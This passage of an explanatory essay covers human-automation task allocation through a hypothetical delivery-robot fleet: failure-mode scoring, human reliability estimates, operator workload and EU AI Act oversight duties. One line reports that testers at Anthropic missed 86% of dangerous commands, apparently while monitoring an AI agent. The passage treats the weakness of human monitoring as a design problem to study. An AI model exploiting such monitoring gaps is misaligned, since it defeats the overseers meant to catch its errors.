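Many analysts then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Suppose a delivery robot could lose track of its position and drive into a cycle lane. The company might score this 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, giving 216. A robot stuck on a railway line might score 10, 2 and 1, giving 20, because it is rare and easy to notice. A parcel left at the wrong door might score 3, 6 and 5, giving 90. The company would then deal with misplaced parcels before robots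 stuck on the railway. Multiplying the scores makes little sense because they are only ranks. A failure that scores 10 for severity is not twice as severe as one that scores 5. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table that puts severity first.

A traditional analysis of the robot's parts would also overlook failures in the exchanges between the robot and the operator. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look for these failures by diagramming everything the person and the machine do, finding each point where one gives something to the other, and asking how that exchange could go wrong. Their questions about the machine's output include how often it is acceptable, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, whether a small change in the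 input changes the output a lot, and whether the output gets worse gradually near the edge of the operating conditions.

Their example is an imaginary AI system that tells an air traffic controller where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. The failures they list include a recommendation that keeps changing and one that takes too long to understand. They then trace each failure back to possible causes, such as unusual data, and forward to possible effects, such as the controller ignoring the recommendations or following them without understanding them. A robot that suggested a new detour every few seconds could have either effect on its operator.

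The delivery company also has to consider how the operator's tools can fail. In *System Performance under Automation Degradation*, Hollnagel, Martinie and colleagues study a tool that helps controllers sequence arriving aircraft. They distinguish between temporary failure, permanent failure and misleading information. The company's fleet map could freeze for ten seconds, go blank for the rest of the shift or show robots in the wrong places. A spare screen might solve the first two problems, but it would show the same wrong positions.

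### Estimating how often the person will fail

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task, as engineers do for valves and pumps. The best-known source of these probabilities is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst breaks a job into steps, finds the nearest match for each step in the handbook's tables, adjusts its probability for the working conditions and combines the adjusted probabilities.

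Checking another person's routine work using written materials is close to the recurring job in this field. The handbook puts the probability that the checker misses an error at 0.1, with an uncertainty factor of five, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5.

The analyst then adjusts the miss rate for factors such as workload, training, the quality of instructions and the layout of the controls. For an experienced worker, the handbook doubles the probability of error when there is very little to do. It multiplies it by five when the workload is heavy and the worker has to keep track of several things at once. The miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for an underloaded checker and to 0.5 for an overloaded one.

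If one person's error makes another's more likely, the analyst can also correct for this by choosing a degree of dependence between the two. At the level the handbook calls high, the probability of the second error rises from p to (1 + p)/2 after the first error, so a miss rate of 0.1 becomes 0.55. Swain and Guttmann devised this correction for people working together, but a similar one seems reasonable for an operator who sees the road only through the robot's camera.

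Suppose each of the 30 robots crosses six roads an hour for 12 hours a day, and wrongly judges a crossing safe once in 10,000 crossings. The fleet would then make about 79 such errors a year. If the operator has to approve each crossing and misses 10% of the errors, about 8 unsafe crossings go ahead. Across the handbook's range of miss rates, that number varies from 2 to 39, and the company might accept 2 but not 39.

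The real uncertainty may be even wider. Swain and Guttmann had few measurements and relied heavily on their own judgement. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, asked teams of analysts to assess the same tasks at a nuclear plant. Their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, even among teams using the same method. The handbook also describes trained plant workers. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, well outside the range for checking routine work.

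These figures are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. If the estimate for an overloaded operator is five times the estimate for one with a normal workload, reducing her workload is probably worthwhile even if both numbers are wrong. But the analyst still has to anticipate the conditions the operator will face. Boeing left out the other alarms when it made its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, and multiplying a figure from a handbook would not have corrected that omission.

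### Assigning the delivery robots' tasks

The company can now list its tasks with the failures of whoever has each one in its first plan:

| Task, and who does it in the first plan | Failure mode | Trigger | Visible? | Time to recover | Does the other party fail too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for people: robot, with the operator watching | Robot does not detect a child | Low sun | No | About 2 seconds | Yes, she sees through the same camera |
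| Crossing a road: operator approves | Operator approves an unsafe crossing | Many routine requests, or a blocked view | No | Under 5 seconds | Yes, if a van blocks the view |
| Getting round an obstruction: operator draws a route | Route includes a kerb the robot cannot climb | Kerb height is hard to judge on video | Yes, the robot gets stuck | Minutes | No, the robot can measure the kerb |
| Keeping track of position: robot, with the operator watching a map | Robot drives in the cycle lane | Tall buildings, or snow over the kerb | No | Seconds | Yes, the map shows the robot's own estimate |
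| Handing over a parcel: robot, with the operator's help | Lid stays locked | Ice, or a customer's flat phone battery | Yes, the customer calls | Minutes | No |
| Crossing a railway: robot, with the operator's help | Wheel sticks beside the rail | Ice, or a worn surface | Yes | Perhaps 30 seconds before a train | Yes, she cannot lift it |

The operator cannot serve as a backup for stopping the robot. If the robot first detects a child three metres away, it has two seconds before it reaches the child. Within that time, the operator would have to be looking at the right one of 30 pictures and react, and the low sun would spoil her picture too. The company should give the whole task to the robot and add a sensor that does not depend on light, such as ultrasound, connected directly to the brakes. It should also remove the task from the operator's job description. Otherwise managers may rely on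 her for protection she cannot provide, and blame her when the robot fails to stop.

Asking the operator to approve road crossings can increase the risk. A robot takes 4.7 seconds to cross a road seven metres wide, and a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time, so the robot needs a clear view of at least 65 metres in each direction. If it sets off three seconds after the operator looked, the car could have been about 106 metres away when she judged the road clear. The robot would have to check again anyway, so the company might as well let it decide and limit the conditions in which it may cross. The company could allow only crossings with traffic signals or a clear view of 100 metres. This limit works only if the robot can measure how far it can see, because a blocked view can look like an empty road.

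The operator should keep the job of finding a way round obstructions. The robot sends her a request for help, so she does not have to watch for the problem, and she can read a handwritten diversion sign. The robot can detect the mistake she is likely to make, so it should be able to reject a route, as Waymo's cars can reject advice. Given what happened with the school bus in Austin, the company should not let her answer override a stop the robot has made for traffic.

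When a robot loses its position, neither it nor its operator can detect the error, because the operator's map shows the same wrong position, so the system needs to be redesigned. The robot could compare its satellite position with one calculated from its wheels and cameras, and stop and alert the operator if the two differ by more than a metre. The operator would then learn of the error, unless both estimates were wrong in the same way.

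The parcel lid can stay as planned, since its failure is obvious and does little harm. Crossing the railway falls in the bottom right-hand corner of Price's matrix. A stuck robot cannot free itself, and a worker on a bicycle might take 15 minutes to reach it. If the only way into a district is across the railway, the company should not deploy the robots there, but it can send a courier on foot.

Assigning part of a task to a machine can be better than assigning all of it. Inagaki's example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded to a ground warning by climbing at full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki thinks the aircraft could have avoided the crash if a machine had retracted them. The pilots could still have made the decision to climb and left the brakes to the machine, since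 there is hardly ever a reason to use full thrust and speed brakes together.

### Checking the whole job

Even if every assignment makes sense, the operator may not have time for all of them. Suppose she gets these requests from 30 robots:

| Task | Requests per robot per hour | Time for each | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving crossings | 6 | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Getting round obstructions | 1 | 60 seconds | 50% |
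| Helping with parcels | 0.5 | 60 seconds | 25% |
| Checking position alerts | 0.4 | 60 seconds | 20% |

Each task alone takes less than 70% of her time, the utilisation at which people in earlier studies began to perform worse. But the company's first plan, without the position alerts, would have taken 125% of her time. The new plan removes the approvals and adds the alerts, which brings the total to 95%. That is still too much, because by the basic queue formula a robot would wait an average of 20 minutes between asking for help and moving again. With 22 robots instead of 30, she would be busy 70% of the time and the average wait would fall to just over three minutes.

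This plan could still fail in snow. If snow hid the pavement edges and all 22 robots raised an alert at once, she would need 22 minutes to handle them all. The company should therefore suspend deliveries when snow is likely, and program the robots to wait where a wheelchair can get past.

At night, with four robots out, she would be busy only 13% of the time. This is less dangerous than it would be for someone watching for rare hazards, because the robots call her when they need help, but she would get little practice. The company could have one night operator serve five cities, which would bring her back to being busy 63% of the time, though she might not know the streets as well.

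The FAA's design standard covers both problems. It advises designers to avoid very low and very high workloads, and requires that people can still recover safely from an emergency if the automation fails. It also requires testing the automation's failure modes with the rest of the system and with realistic users. For the delivery company, this would mean a trial in which the map sometimes shows the wrong position while the operator is busy with something else.

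Time is only one measure of a job. Johnson simulated four ways of dividing the work of landing an airliner between the pilot and the automation in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a project for NASA. The measures included how often the automation interrupted the pilot, how well each party's tasks fitted together, and whether the party responsible for a task also controlled it. When the pilot is still responsible for something the automation controls, the pilot has to monitor it, and the simulation counted this extra work separately. The delivery company's first plan had the same mismatch, because the operator was responsible for stops that only the robot could make in time.

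### The legal duty to provide human oversight

Designers of some AI systems will soon have less freedom to remove the human operator. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include some that make decisions about jobs or education and some that keep regulated products safe. Under the article as adopted in 2024, an overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

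These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). This was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show they comply. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard, on quality management, so companies have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

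Ben Green, a technology policy scholar (not the Green who wrote about the Uber crash), has a more basic objection to such rules. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it only then. He considers the policies worse than useless because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, since a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes, and let the agency and the seller blame that person when she doesn't.

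One reply is that Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, not just a person beside the machine, so a system that nobody could oversee would break the law. On this reading, Green's evidence is a reason to keep some products off the market. But inspectors would have to check compliance, and without a standard for effective oversight, a company might satisfy them with a stop button, a training course and a screen that nobody has time to read.

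Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can easily fail and that in some situations it may not be humanly possible. They propose spreading it over several people and longer periods. One person would correct individual outputs, developers would look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff could demand changes. The delivery company could have an engineer review a month of road crossings and give a safety officer the power to suspend a route. Neither would have to react within seconds, but they could prevent only the next accident and would not help the first pedestrian.

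Another defence of human involvement is that people affected by a decision deserve someone who will listen to them and take responsibility for it, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the algorithm. This is a good argument when an agency refuses someone a benefit and the person has time to object. It has little force when a robot is about to cross a road, because nobody has time to object.

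Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review both. This is more demanding than requiring a person to be present, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that it is feasible for common tasks. It would be much harder for rare failures. The delivery company could measure how often its operator catches a wrong position on the map, but it could not wait for enough robots to get stuck in front of trains to measure how well the operator responds.
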